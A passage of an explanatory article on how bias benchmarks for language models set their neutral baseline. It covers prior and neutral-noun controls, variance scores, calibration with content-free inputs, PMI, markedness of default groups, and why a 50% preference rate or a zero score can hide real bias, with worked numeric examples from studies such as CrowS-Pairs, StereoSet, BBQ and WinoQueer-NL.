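| *C*, "Veterans" | −9 | −25 | −34 |
| *C*, "People" | −6 | −26 | −32 |

The raw preference for the stereotype is −30 − (−34) = 4. The neutral level is −27 − (−32) = 5. Since 4 is less than 5, the model counts as preferring the counter-stereotype, by 1. The lower probability of the word "Veterans" does not affect this result because it lowers both scores by 3 and cancels out.

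In general, let *b* be the text before the noun, *g* the group noun, *n* the neutral noun and *a* the text after it. The text before the noun is the same in a sentence and its control, so its probability drops out and

$$\delta(x) = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(g\mid b)}{p(n\mid b)}}_{\text{noun}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(a\mid b,g)}{p(a\mid b,n)}}_{\text{rest}}$$

The noun's part cancels between *S* and *C* when both sentences have the same text before the noun, as they do when both begin with it. Otherwise it remains in the score. In "The landlord distrusts veterans" and "The landlord trusts veterans", only a full stop follows the noun, so the noun's part makes up almost the whole score. If "veterans" is less likely than "people" by 3 after "distrusts" and by 6 after "trusts", the stereotype scores higher by 3. The score doesn't show whether the model links veterans with distrust or "trusts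 people" is simply a common phrase.

Makovska and colleagues needed this control because their counter-stereotypes are longer than the stereotypes in 84% of cases. Adding up log-probabilities favours the shorter sentence, and averaging them per token or per byte favoured the longer one. A control of almost the same length removes most of this effect of length. The control must also be a natural sentence, because an awkward one has a low probability, which raises δ and makes the original look more closely tied to the group. Makovska and colleagues made their controls with fixed replacement rules and had a language model check them, without human review.

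### Measuring against a named group

Some researchers skip the neutral term and pick one group as the zero point. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* compares seven combinations of race and gender with white men. For a word *w*, a group *D* and a sentence *S* from real hospital notes, the score is

$$\log p(w \mid S, D) - \log p(w \mid S, \text{white man})$$

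The general frequency of *w* cancels because the same word appears on both sides. The frequency of the group term isn't part of the calculation, because the sentence already contains the term and the model never has to predict it.

Every score depends on which group is chosen as the reference. Suppose the log-probability of "agitated" is −4.0 for white men, −4.6 for Black women and −3.7 for Hispanic men. With white men as the reference, Black women score −0.6 and Hispanic men 0.3. With Black women as the reference, white men score 0.6 and Hispanic men 0.9. The gaps between groups are the same, but the word now appears more likely than neutral for both of the other groups.

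The reference group, here white men, always scores 0, so anything peculiar to it shows up as a deviation in all the other groups. In the audit, ClinicalBERT gave "refused" a significantly lower probability for Hispanic men, Black women and white women than for white men. The audit describes this as suppression of the word for those three groups, but it could just as accurately be described as an unusually high probability for white men.

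The audit also compared the direction of its results with the hospital notes ClinicalBERT was trained on. "Refused" occurs 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes on Black patients and 7.75 times in notes on white patients, but the model leans the opposite way for Black women. Of 32 significant differences from white men, 21 were in the opposite direction from the notes.

### Requiring the same score for every group

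With many groups, one can drop the reference group and measure how far the scores spread. The neutral level is then a variance of zero. Lan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *McBE*, a Chinese benchmark of 4,077 items, fill the gap in a sentence with each word from a list and compute the negative log-likelihood of each version, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed. One item links the standing of a person's undergraduate university with diligence in graduate school, and the list runs from "outstanding" to "low level". The variance *V* of these values becomes a score out of 100:

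$$\text{score} = 100\,e^{-rV}, \qquad r = \frac{2e}{3} \approx 1.81$$

No variance gives 100, which Lan and colleagues say does not guarantee that a model is free of bias.

The method doesn't control for word frequency. Suppose three group terms have priors of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely after each of them. The model doesn't associate the claim with one group more than another, but the variance is 0.93 and the score is 19. The score also depends heavily on whether the log-likelihood is summed or averaged over tokens. For a sentence of 20 tokens, averaging shrinks the variance by a factor of 400 and raises the score to 99.6. Zero variance is the ideal in both cases, but a score of 90 would mean something quite different in each.

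*Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021) had already combined zero variance with division by the prior. Its Categorical Bias score is the variance of log(*p*<sub>tgt</sub>/*p*<sub>prior</sub>) across groups, averaged over templates and attributes. In the example with three group terms, the score would correctly be 0. With only two groups, it equals a quarter of the squared score from Kurita and colleagues, so the programmer example gives 0.47² / 4 = 0.055. Squaring loses the sign, and a single number for thirty nationalities can't show which of them stands out.

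Even the corrected variance can pick up things other than bias. It was 0.81 for English BERT but 392.89 for a multilingual BERT in Korean. The Korean figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 in log-probability, which means that nationalities typically differ by a factor of several hundred million, too much to plausibly be prejudice. One possible source is how multi-token names are handled. Ahn and Oh give such a name several blanks and multiply the probabilities of its pieces, so errors in the pieces can compound.

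*Social Bias Probing* (Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) uses perplexity to try to stop rare group terms from distorting the bias score in left-to-right models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so more likely text has a lower value. The method divides the perplexity of the whole sentence by that of the group term alone, takes the logarithm, and computes the variance across groups. This formula overcorrects for rare terms.

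Two group terms of one token each might have negative log-probabilities of 6 and 12. If the same four-token claim follows each term and has a negative log-probability of 12 in both cases, a successful control would give both groups the same score. The averages per token are 18/5 = 3.6 for the common term and 24/5 = 4.8 for the rare one. Dividing the sentence's perplexity by the group term's perplexity means subtracting their logarithms, which leaves 3.6 − 6 = −2.4 and 4.8 − 12 = −7.2. The rare term looked slightly less connected with the claim before this correction but looks far more connected afterwards, and the gap has grown from 1.2 to 4.8. Subtracting the group term's total log-probability before averaging would have avoided this.

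### Content-free inputs and pointwise mutual information

A related problem occurs when a language model sorts texts into categories. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive" and asked it to label a third. When the third review was just "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. An input without content should favour neither label, so they divided each label's probability by its average probability across three such inputs: "N/A", the mask marker written out as text, and an empty string.

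If a real review gets 60% for "Positive", the corrected values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the label changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The neutral level for this prompt is 61.8% instead of 50%. On a log-ratio scale, it is ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48. The method is still a standard baseline. *RBCorr* (2026) tests a version that divides by the average content-free probability. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) subtracts the log ratio instead, and applies the method to diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right.

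A bias test could use this correction when it asks a model yes-or-no questions about one group, because the model may lean towards "yes" whatever the question. When a test compares two groups under the same prompt, the divisor is the same for both, so it cancels in the difference between their log ratios.

Inputs without content can still favour an answer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the results of the open model GPT-J. In a hate speech test, random English words left a bias towards the label "hate", but words drawn at random from the test's own texts gradually removed it. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure in tasks where the model judges whether one text follows from another. When both texts are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "entailment".

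In classification, researchers can check whether a control has worked because they know the correct labels. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have increased accuracy to 94%. A bias test has no correct labels to check against. The test itself was supposed to settle whether the neutral level for "veterans are unreliable" should be 50% or 68%, so a bad control can go unnoticed.

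Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, approached the same problem through pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much likelier one text becomes given another:

$$\operatorname{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x)}$$

If *x* is the attribute and *y* is the group term, the first form is the prior correction of Kurita and colleagues. The second form scores the attribute given the group term, which corresponds to the approach of Nangia and colleagues. Both gave −0.47 for "programmer" because they are two forms of the same quantity.

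Holtzman and colleagues wanted to fix a different problem, which is that a model must divide its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. "Whirlpool bath" can get a low probability because some of it goes to "bathtub", an easier way to say it. The same could happen to a group with many names. If a model splits its probability between "women", "ladies" and "females", each name looks weakly associated with everything. Dividing by *P*(*y*) compensates if the split is about the same in every context.

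*P*(*y*), the probability of a phrase with nothing before it, is hard to estimate with left-to-right models. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates "vary wildly" in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did not learn to predict isolated fragments. The researchers instead use the phrase's probability after a short lead-in that sets the type of text, usually the end of the full prompt. For "The bar closed because", the lead-in is "because".

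In a bias test, the lead-in for "The nurse said that" could be "said that". Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.60 after the full text and 0.25 after the lead-in, and gives "he" 0.30 and 0.35. The corrected score is ln(0.60/0.25) − ln(0.30/0.35) = 1.03, while the uncorrected score is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. A different lead-in would give a different prior and so a different neutral level.

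The correction doesn't always help. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues. An answer's probability without the question can contain useful information, and dividing by it removes that information.

### Which models allow which method

The choice of control depends partly on what a model lets researchers see.

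| Control | Masked model | Left-to-right model with visible probabilities | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Hide the attribute too | Use a short lead-in | No direct equivalent |
| "People" or no group | Score the shared words | Score both sentences | Compare paired prompts |
| Named group | Score the same word for both groups | Score the same continuation for both groups | Compare paired prompts |
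| Zero variance | Use prior-corrected probabilities | Use sentence log-probabilities | Count how often each option wins |
| Content-free input | Seldom needed | Divide by its label probabilities | Count answers over many repeats |

Nangia and colleagues limited their method to masked models because the group words can appear anywhere in a sentence, and they knew of no workable way to make a left-to-right model account for later words. This problem does not arise if the group term comes first, because the model's probabilities for the rest of the sentence already depend on it.

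For closed models, Lan and colleagues offer a version of their variance score that needs only the model's answers. They show the model two versions of a sentence and ask which is more likely, covering every possible pair in both orders. The score is the variance of how often each version is chosen, instead of the variance of the log-likelihoods.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired-prompt method to eleven chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model reads an emergency call and assigns it one of five priority levels, coded as 1 to 5. The score is the average level when the caller mentions, for example, that the suspect is a Black man, minus the average when the caller does not mention race. If the averages are 3.4 and 3.1, the score is 0.3. For each comparison, the model reads each version of the call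 30 times, with small talk before and after it that changes between repeats but is the same in both versions.

The control is a call that doesn't mention race, so a positive score could mean that the model reacts to Black suspects or that it reacts to any physical description. A third version with a white suspect would distinguish between these explanations. For gender, Guey and colleagues compare a man directly with a woman. That score shows which of them gets higher priority, but not whether the model raises one or lowers the other.

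Answers are also much coarser than probabilities. Guey and colleagues set the models to return their most likely answer each time. If mentioning race raises the probability of the second-highest level from 51% to 95%, the answer stays the same and the score is 0, although the log-probability of that level has risen by 0.62.

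## Are words such as "person" neutral?

A control that replaces a group's name with "people" works only if "people" doesn't itself suggest a group, which is doubtful. "The surgeon picked up a scalpel" mentions neither gender nor race, but many readers will picture a white man. If a model has learned the same association from its training text, subtracting the "neutral" sentence's score also subtracts part of what the model associates with white men.

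### Markedness and reporting bias

Linguists call a form *marked* when it has something added. "Books" has an -s to show that it is plural, while the singular "book" is unmarked. As *Marked Personas* (2023) recounts, the linguist Linda Waugh extended the idea to gender and race in 1982. Speakers name a group when it departs from what listeners assume, so they call a woman who runs a company a "female CEO" and a man a "CEO". The plain word therefore implies the assumed group in practice, although in principle it covers everyone.

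Markedness is closely related to *reporting bias*, the tendency of text to leave out what readers would take for granted. People breathe all the time and seldom commit murder, but writers rarely mention breathing. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that reporting bias leads language models to misjudge how common such actions are.

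This causes two problems for bias tests. A sentence that names no group may still suggest the default group, and people rarely write sentences that name the default group, such as one about "a white cartoonist".

### Naming the default group

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, examined what happens when a test names white people. They had models classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and changed only the race each sentence mentioned. One set of templates is largely about culture and heritage ("It was a splendid show of [group] heritage"), another describes jobs in neutral terms, and a third makes short statements about what someone was or did. The ten models ranged from RoBERTa to Llama-3 and Mistral, with up to 13 billion parameters. Before the test, each model was trained five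 times on a standard collection of 11,855 labelled sentences.

The main score for a racial group is the share of positive and neutral sentences that a model wrongly labels negative, minus the average share over six racial groups. If the share is 14% for white people and the average is 10%, the score is 4 percentage points. A second score does the same for sentences that the model wrongly labels positive.

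On the heritage templates, most models misclassified sentences about white people as negative significantly more often than average, and every model misclassified them as positive less often than average. On the job descriptions, every model again misclassified sentences about white people as positive less often than average, but several misclassified them as negative about as often as average. The third set showed a similar pattern with smaller differences.

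Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects hostility to white people. They attribute it to markedness. Writers in mostly white countries seldom state that someone is white, so the training text contains few sentences like the templates. A model is therefore more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar phrase such as "a white cartoonist", and the test counts those mistakes as bias.

The extra training on labelled sentences could instead have caused the pattern. In a test of this explanation, six models classified the heritage templates from a prompt alone. The gaps varied more, but most settings showed the same pattern.

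The models may really treat white people more negatively, perhaps because text that mentions whiteness is often critical, and this is harder to rule out. Heterosexual people and men, who are the default groups for sexuality and gender, showed similar gaps, which both markedness and hostility towards dominant groups predict. Unfamiliarity is also a better explanation for a model making mistakes than for those mistakes being negative. The gaps for African Americans were often similar too, even though American texts frequently state that someone is Black.

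The result may also depend on a single adjective, "white". The heritage set has 300 sentences for white people, 600 for African Americans and 900 for American Indians, which suggests one, two and three adjectives. "A splendid show of white heritage" can bring white nationalism to mind in a way that "Hispanic heritage" does not, so a negative rating may be correct. This can't explain the result for the job descriptions, but the score there is relative to the average of all groups, so the models may simply have treated a mention of any other group as a positive signal.

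Markedness is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. Kohankhaki and colleagues say that confirming it would probably require training a model from scratch on text that marks all groups consistently, which would be expensive. The problem may also be shrinking. The average gap in negative errors between the highest and lowest groups was 0.207 in Llama-2-13B and 0.020 in Llama-3-8B.

The same doubt affects tests that compare a minority with an explicitly named majority. *WinoQueer-NL* compares transgender and non-binary people with "cis" people, and gay, lesbian, bisexual, pansexual and asexual people with "hetero" people. Averaged over thirteen models, the preference rate for the stereotype was 74% for transgender people, 79% for non-binary people, and between 37% and 60% for the other five groups. The models may well have stronger stereotypes about transgender and non-binary people,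 but the word "cis" would also raise both rates if it is so rare that it makes the rest of any sentence less likely.

### What "person" suggests

The most direct evidence about "person" comes from word vectors and is now mainly of historical interest. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used vectors trained on 630 billion words of web text from 2017 to compare 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men, with a medium effect size of 0.465. The result held for a second set of vectors, for medical text, and when words such as "he" that can refer to a person of unknown gender were removed. Word frequency does not explain the result, because words for men were not significantly more common than words for women.

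They also found that words for women were closer to traits considered typical of women than to traits considered typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both. WEAT can't detect this asymmetry because it subtracts twice, which leaves only the difference between the two groups.

*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) found a stronger effect in a test of inference. Dawkins gave a small model built on word vectors the sentence "A person prepared a meal". Neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal" follows from this, since a person can be of any gender, but the model assigned a probability of 0.93 that the first follows and 0.24 that the second does.

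Recent models also have defaults, but the direction varies. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six chat models continue a story about a talking animal of unstated gender. Across 23,800 stories, 40.6% of the animals were male and 2.2% female. In the rest, the models used a neutral pronoun, usually "it", or repeated the animal's name. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories. When people continued almost the same story, they made the animal male about as often as the six models did overall (39.9%), but female much more often (13.4%).

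Stories about jobs give the opposite result. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten chat models for story openings about people in 106 occupations. Averaged across the occupations, every model's share of male characters was lower than the share of men in the US workforce, by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o. In the animal stories, fewer than 4% of GPT-4o's characters were female. One difference is that Chen and colleagues asked for the character's full name, which almost forces a model to choose a gender. Another is that developers have had more reason to correct stereotypes about jobs than about animal characters. The older GPT-2 XL, which was not trained for conversation, made 82% of the characters in the job stories male.

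*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) used a third kind of story, and the results leaned male again. Every model gave more male gender cues than female ones, and on average 61% of the cues were male.

These studies count characters in finished stories, whereas a control uses the probability of a sentence about "people". A model's default gender could differ between the two, so the story results can't be used to correct a bias score. Given these results, though, it isn't safe to assume that "person" means a man in every current model, or that it is neutral in any of them.

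In languages with grammatical gender, the supposedly neutral form may be masculine. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) reports that these languages use the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender is irrelevant, and cites psychological studies in which this use makes readers think of men. A control sentence in such a language can therefore have the same grammatical form as a sentence about men.

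### Sentence frames that were meant to be neutral

The words around the group term may not be neutral either. Early tests of BERT-type models used "semantically bleached" templates, such as "This is the [blank]", which should contain no information relevant to the bias. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) checked whether these templates were interchangeable. They made 20 random sets of ten professions and scored each set for gender bias with several templates. If the templates added nothing, they should have ranked the sets in much the same order, but the correlations between their scores were often weak and sometimes negative. "There is the [blank]" and "The [blank] is there" use the same words, but their scores had a slight negative correlation.

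They also compared the words the model predicted for the blank. Their measure, relative entropy, is 0 when two templates give identical predictions and grows as the predictions diverge. The table shows the distance of four templates from "This is the [blank]".

| Template | All words | Gendered words only |
|---|---|---|
| "That is the [blank]" | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "The [blank] is a person" | 2.35 | 0.17 |
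| "The [blank] is a [blank]" | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| "The [blank] is a nurse with superior technical skills" | 5.02 | 0.72 |

For gendered words, the sentence about a nurse is closer to "This is the [blank]" than the template with two blanks is. Kurita and colleagues use the two-blank form to measure the prior, so a prior from one "empty" frame may be quite wrong for another. Scores based on the group term's vector were more stable than those based on the whole sentence's vector, but the templates were not equivalent under either method.

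*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) also found, in four practical language tasks, that small changes to a template could move the bias score in different directions even when they preserved the template's meaning.

### How a male "person" changes the scores

Suppose a model treats "person" as a mixture of "man" and "woman", with a share *m* of men. The probability of an attribute *a* after "person" is then

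$$p(a\mid\text{person}) = m\,p(a\mid\text{man}) + (1-m)\,p(a\mid\text{woman})$$

In an invented example, a model gives "can fix a car" a probability of 0.04 after "The man" and 0.01 after "The woman". Each group's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability for "person".

| Share of men in "person" | Score for men | Score for women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 1.39 |
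| 75% | 0.21 | −1.18 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.00 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

As "person" becomes more male, the association for men shrinks towards zero and the one for women grows. In the last row, men look perfectly neutral and women account for the whole difference, although the model's predictions for both groups are the same as in the first row.

The same distortion occurs for an attribute that the model links with women. If "does the ironing" has a probability of 0.01 for men and 0.04 for women, changing "person" from 50% to 75% male raises the women's score from 0.47 to 0.83 and the men's from −0.92 to −0.56. Researchers using this control could therefore conclude that models stereotype women more than men, even though only the control has changed.

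A male lean in "people" can also affect scores for groups other than men and women. Most veterans are men, so if "people" leans male, the model will associate a trait it links with men with both "veterans" and "people". Part of that association will cancel when "people" replaces "veterans", and the score would understate how strongly the model links veterans with the trait, compared with a mixed population.

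### Choosing a better control

Using several neutral nouns at least reveals the problem. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 400 pictures per noun with each of two image generators and used software to classify the people in them. Because the results are for images, they show only how much the choice of noun can matter, not how much it matters in language models.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
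|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Averaging the nouns would not make either model neutral, because an average removes only the differences between nouns and leaves any default they share. The averages are 70.6% men for one model and 6.3% for the other. Averaging would help even less with race, since the software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white. The range across nouns is more useful because it shows when a bias score depends on the noun, for example by changing sign when "someone" replaces "a person".

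Another option is to use the average of all the groups as the neutral level, as Kohankhaki and colleagues do with their six racial groups. This avoids using a single word to stand for everyone, but the zero then depends on which groups are included and how much weight each gets. With two groups, averaging the log-probabilities adds no information, because the two scores are always half the difference between the groups, with opposite signs. In the car example, the difference of 1.39 becomes 0.69 for men and −0.69 for women. This would hide an asymmetry of the kind that Bailey and colleagues found.

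Researchers can also drop the neutral term and report only the difference between groups. This difference, shown in the last column of the car table, stays at 1.39 whatever "person" means. It is the safest choice for comparing men and women, since English has ordinary words for both, but it can't show which of the two a model treats as unusual. The comparison works less well when one group seldom has a name. Veterans, for example, have no natural counterpart except "civilians" or "non-veterans". Makovska and colleagues face this problem in the multiple-choice part of their benchmark, where they contrast a person with displaced status with a "person without displacement experience". Few people would write that phrase, so it could cause the same trouble that "white" may cause in the heritage templates. They can partly check for this, because some of their questions state who did what, and a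 model should answer those equally well whichever person is the culprit.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing marked and unmarked versions of the same text, such as "a white CEO" and "a CEO". They point out that the unmarked version probably stands for a mixture of groups, and that a researcher must first find out which group the model treats as the default. With visible probabilities, the mixture formula gives a rough way to do that:

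$$m = \frac{p(a\mid\text{person}) - p(a\mid\text{woman})}{p(a\mid\text{man}) - p(a\mid\text{woman})}$$

If "can fix a car" has a probability of 0.0325 after "The person", *m* is 0.0225 / 0.03 = 0.75. Values that stay near 0.75 across many attributes would indicate a male default that a study could correct for. Values that scatter widely or fall outside 0 to 1 would mean that "person" is not a mixture of the two words. It may just be a more formal word used in different kinds of sentences, in which case the difference between men and women is the only one of these scores worth reporting.

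## Does a score at chance level mean that a model has no preference?

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both report a preference rate, the share of sentence pairs in which the model scores the stereotyped sentence higher. They take 50% as the neutral level, so they need no neutral word such as "person". A model with no preference should have a rate of about 50%. But a model with strong preferences can also have a rate of 50%, if it favours the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs and the other sentence in the rest.

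### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs count

Liu (2024), in *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, writes the preference rate for *N* pairs as

$$\text{preference rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(f(S_i) > f(C_i)\big)$$

Here *f* is the model's score for a sentence, *S*ᵢ is the stereotyped sentence and *C*ᵢ is its counterpart. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Every pair therefore has equal weight, however large the gap between its two scores.

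In CrowS-Pairs, both sentences make the same claim about different groups. StereoSet keeps the group and changes the claim. In "Girls tend to be more [blank] than boys", the stereotyped option is "soft" and its counterpart is "determined". Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, added a meaningless option, here "fish". It gives them a language modelling score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. With *L* for this score and *p* for the preference rate, their combined score is

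$$\text{combined score} = L \times \frac{\min(p,\,100-p)}{50}$$

| Model | Language modelling score | Preference rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-2 large (2019) | 88.3 | 60.1 | 70.5 |

RoBERTa-base looks almost neutral, with a preference rate of 50.5%, but it prefers the meaningless option in nearly a third of comparisons. The 50.5% also averages a rate above 50% on fill-in-the-blank items (53.6%) with one below 50% on items where the model chooses a follow-up sentence (47.4%). Across all the models they tested, Nadeem and colleagues found that better language models tended to have higher preference rates, so part of RoBERTa-base's apparent neutrality probably comes from poor performance on the test.

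The combined score ranks GPT-2 large above RoBERTa-base, even though GPT-2 large leans more towards stereotypes. But a low combined score can result from either weak language modelling or strong bias. A perfect language model that picks the stereotype in 75% of pairs would get 100 × 25/50 = 50, the same as a model that chooses at random, so the two components are more informative than their product.

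### Three ways to reach 50%

The table below gives invented differences in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and its counterpart for four pairs. A difference of 6 means that the model assigns the stereotyped sentence about 400 times the probability of its counterpart.

| Model | Four differences | Average | Average size, ignoring sign | Meaningful option preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
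| Nearly indifferent | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Opposite preferences | 6, 6, −6, −6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Large against tiny | 6, 6, −0.1, −0.1 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 100% |
| Too weak | 1, −2, 2, −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |

All four models have a preference rate of 50%, but only the nearly indifferent model has no substantial preference. The model with opposite preferences might stereotype women in the first two pairs and lean against a stereotype of veterans in the others. The "large against tiny" model has two strong stereotypes, but two negligible opposite preferences cancel them in the count. The weak model's differences are little evidence of how it treats groups, because it can't distinguish meaningful sentences from nonsense.

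Nangia and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They expected an unbiased model to score 50% and its gaps between paired sentences to cluster tightly around zero. The second condition would rule out the models with opposite or lopsided preferences, but it isn't part of the CrowS-Pairs score.

Liu proposes comparing whole distributions of scores instead. The method fits one bell curve to the scores of the stereotyped sentences and another to those of their counterparts. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the curves in both directions, because this measure of difference can depend on which curve comes first. The bias score is the larger of the two divergences as a percentage of their sum, and 50 again means no bias.

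A model can get a neutral score on Liu's measure even if it consistently prefers stereotyped sentences. When two bell curves have the same width, the divergence between them is the same in both directions, however far apart they are. A model that scored every stereotyped sentence 10 points above its counterpart would therefore get exactly 50, despite a preference rate of 100%. Liu also uses a second measure, in which 100 is ideal. It would reflect this shift, but it ignores which sentences are paired. If two stereotyped sentences score −20 and −30 and their counterparts score −30 and −20, the two sets of scores are identical and the model gets 100.

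### An average of 50.53% in Dutch models

Preferences do cancel out on this scale in practice. Thirteen models have an average preference rate of 50.53% over the 42,906 sentence pairs of *WinoQueer-NL*, but four of them have preferences that this average hides.

| Model | All pairs | Transgender | Non-binary | LGBTQ | Gay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje | 51.95 | 84.87 | 71.21 | 20.71 | 49.58 |
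| GPT-2 Dutch large | 65.29 | 96.80 | 90.14 | 50.69 | 63.70 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 37.41 | 90.46 | 67.80 | 23.05 | 42.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.18 | 56.01 | 96.42 | 49.68 | 5.85 |

BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, comes closest to 50% overall, but it prefers the stereotype in 85% of pairs about transgender people and in only 21% of pairs that use the umbrella term "LGBTQ". The average also depends on how many pairs each identity has. "LGBTQ" and "queer" make up 48% of all pairs and have low rates of stereotype preference. Weighting every identity equally raises the average over the thirteen models from 50.53% to 55.63%.

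Separate scores for each identity help, but a single identity's score can still hide opposing preferences. GPT-2 Dutch large's score of 50.69% for "LGBTQ" could combine stereotypes that the model strongly prefers with others that it strongly disfavours. Extreme scores are ambiguous too. Llama-3.2-1B's score of 5.85% for gay people could reflect weak stereotypes, a bias against heterosexual people, or an unusual response to the Dutch word "hetero". *WinoQueer-NL* sets no threshold for "neutral", and for these reasons it offers its scores only for comparing models and identities within the benchmark.

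### Neutral because incompetent

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) calls it *vacuous neutrality* when a model gets a low bias score without reasoning well, for example by guessing at random or always picking the same option. The paper tests nine small chat models, with 0.5 to about 4 billion parameters, on the question-answering benchmark BBQ.

BBQ pairs negative questions ("Who was rude?") with non-negative ones ("Who was polite?"). An answer counts as biased if it names the member of the stereotyped group in the negative question or the other person in the non-negative one. Leaving out "Unknown" answers, the bias score is

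$$s = 2\,\frac{\text{biased answers}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

A model that names the member of the stereotyped group every time gives one biased and one unbiased answer per pair of questions, so *s* = 2 × ½ − 1 = 0. In the questions on disability, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, named the member of the stereotyped group about 154 times for every time it named the other person.

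Most of the nine models' scores fell within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and the Qwen models stayed closest to zero. But the Qwen models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only about 16% on the questions that didn't give enough information to answer them. If F1 is an average over the three answer letters, a model that always picks the same letter gets about 17%, so the Qwen models' answers may have depended little on the questions.

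Low bias and competence can go together. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini also had low bias scores, and its F1 was above 90% on the same kind of question. On age and nationality, Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 above 80% when the text gave the answer but below 9% when the right answer was "Unknown", so it could read the text but guessed when it should have declined. Only Phi-3.5-Mini and Phi-4-Mini passed all four of Manduru and Domeniconi's checks, which covered bias, accuracy, the use of "Unknown" and preference for particular answer letters.

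### The zero of the word association test

Larger chat models seldom fail so plainly, but a score of zero can mislead for them as well. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, the journal version of their word-list study, define the score for names *a* and *b* and word lists *A* and *B* as

$$\text{score} = \frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)} + \frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)} - 1$$

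where *N*(*a*, *A*) is the number of words from list *A* that the model pairs with *a*. The score runs from −1 to 1. In one response they quote, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences. Each label appears seven times, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

With lists of equal length, the score is 0 when the model assigns "girl" to as many humanities as sciences. If each label appears seven times, a score of 0 is impossible because seven is odd, and the closest possible scores are 0.14 and −0.14. A model that assigned seven of each label at random would score 0.43 or more on about one list in seven. Zero is therefore meaningful only as an average over many lists. Bai and colleagues used 33,600 scores, but even an average over that many can hide opposite preferences.

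The formula divides by the number of times the model uses each name, but the article's worked example with "Julia" and "Ben" divides by the length of each word list and gets 0.29. By the formula, the same answers score 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35, because the model uses "Julia" 4 times and "Ben" 10 times. As long as the model uses both names, the two methods give 0 for the same answers. If it writes "Ben" after every word, the example's method gives 0, but the formula gives no score because the fraction for "Julia" is 0/0.

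A model that scores zero on an association test may still show bias in other tasks, even if the score is accurate. Across the eight models, the word lists showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names. But when Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which of two applicants should apply for which job, it tended to recommend people with Asian and Hispanic names for the lower-status job.

### Refusals

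The chat models never refused the word lists, but they refused 20% of the decision tasks. The neutral level for those tasks is 50%, and refusals can move a score towards or away from it. Suppose a model refuses a third of the questions and makes the stereotyped choice in three quarters of the rest. If refusals are counted in the total, the stereotyped share is ⅔ × ¾ = 50%, and the model looks neutral. If they are excluded, the share is 75%.

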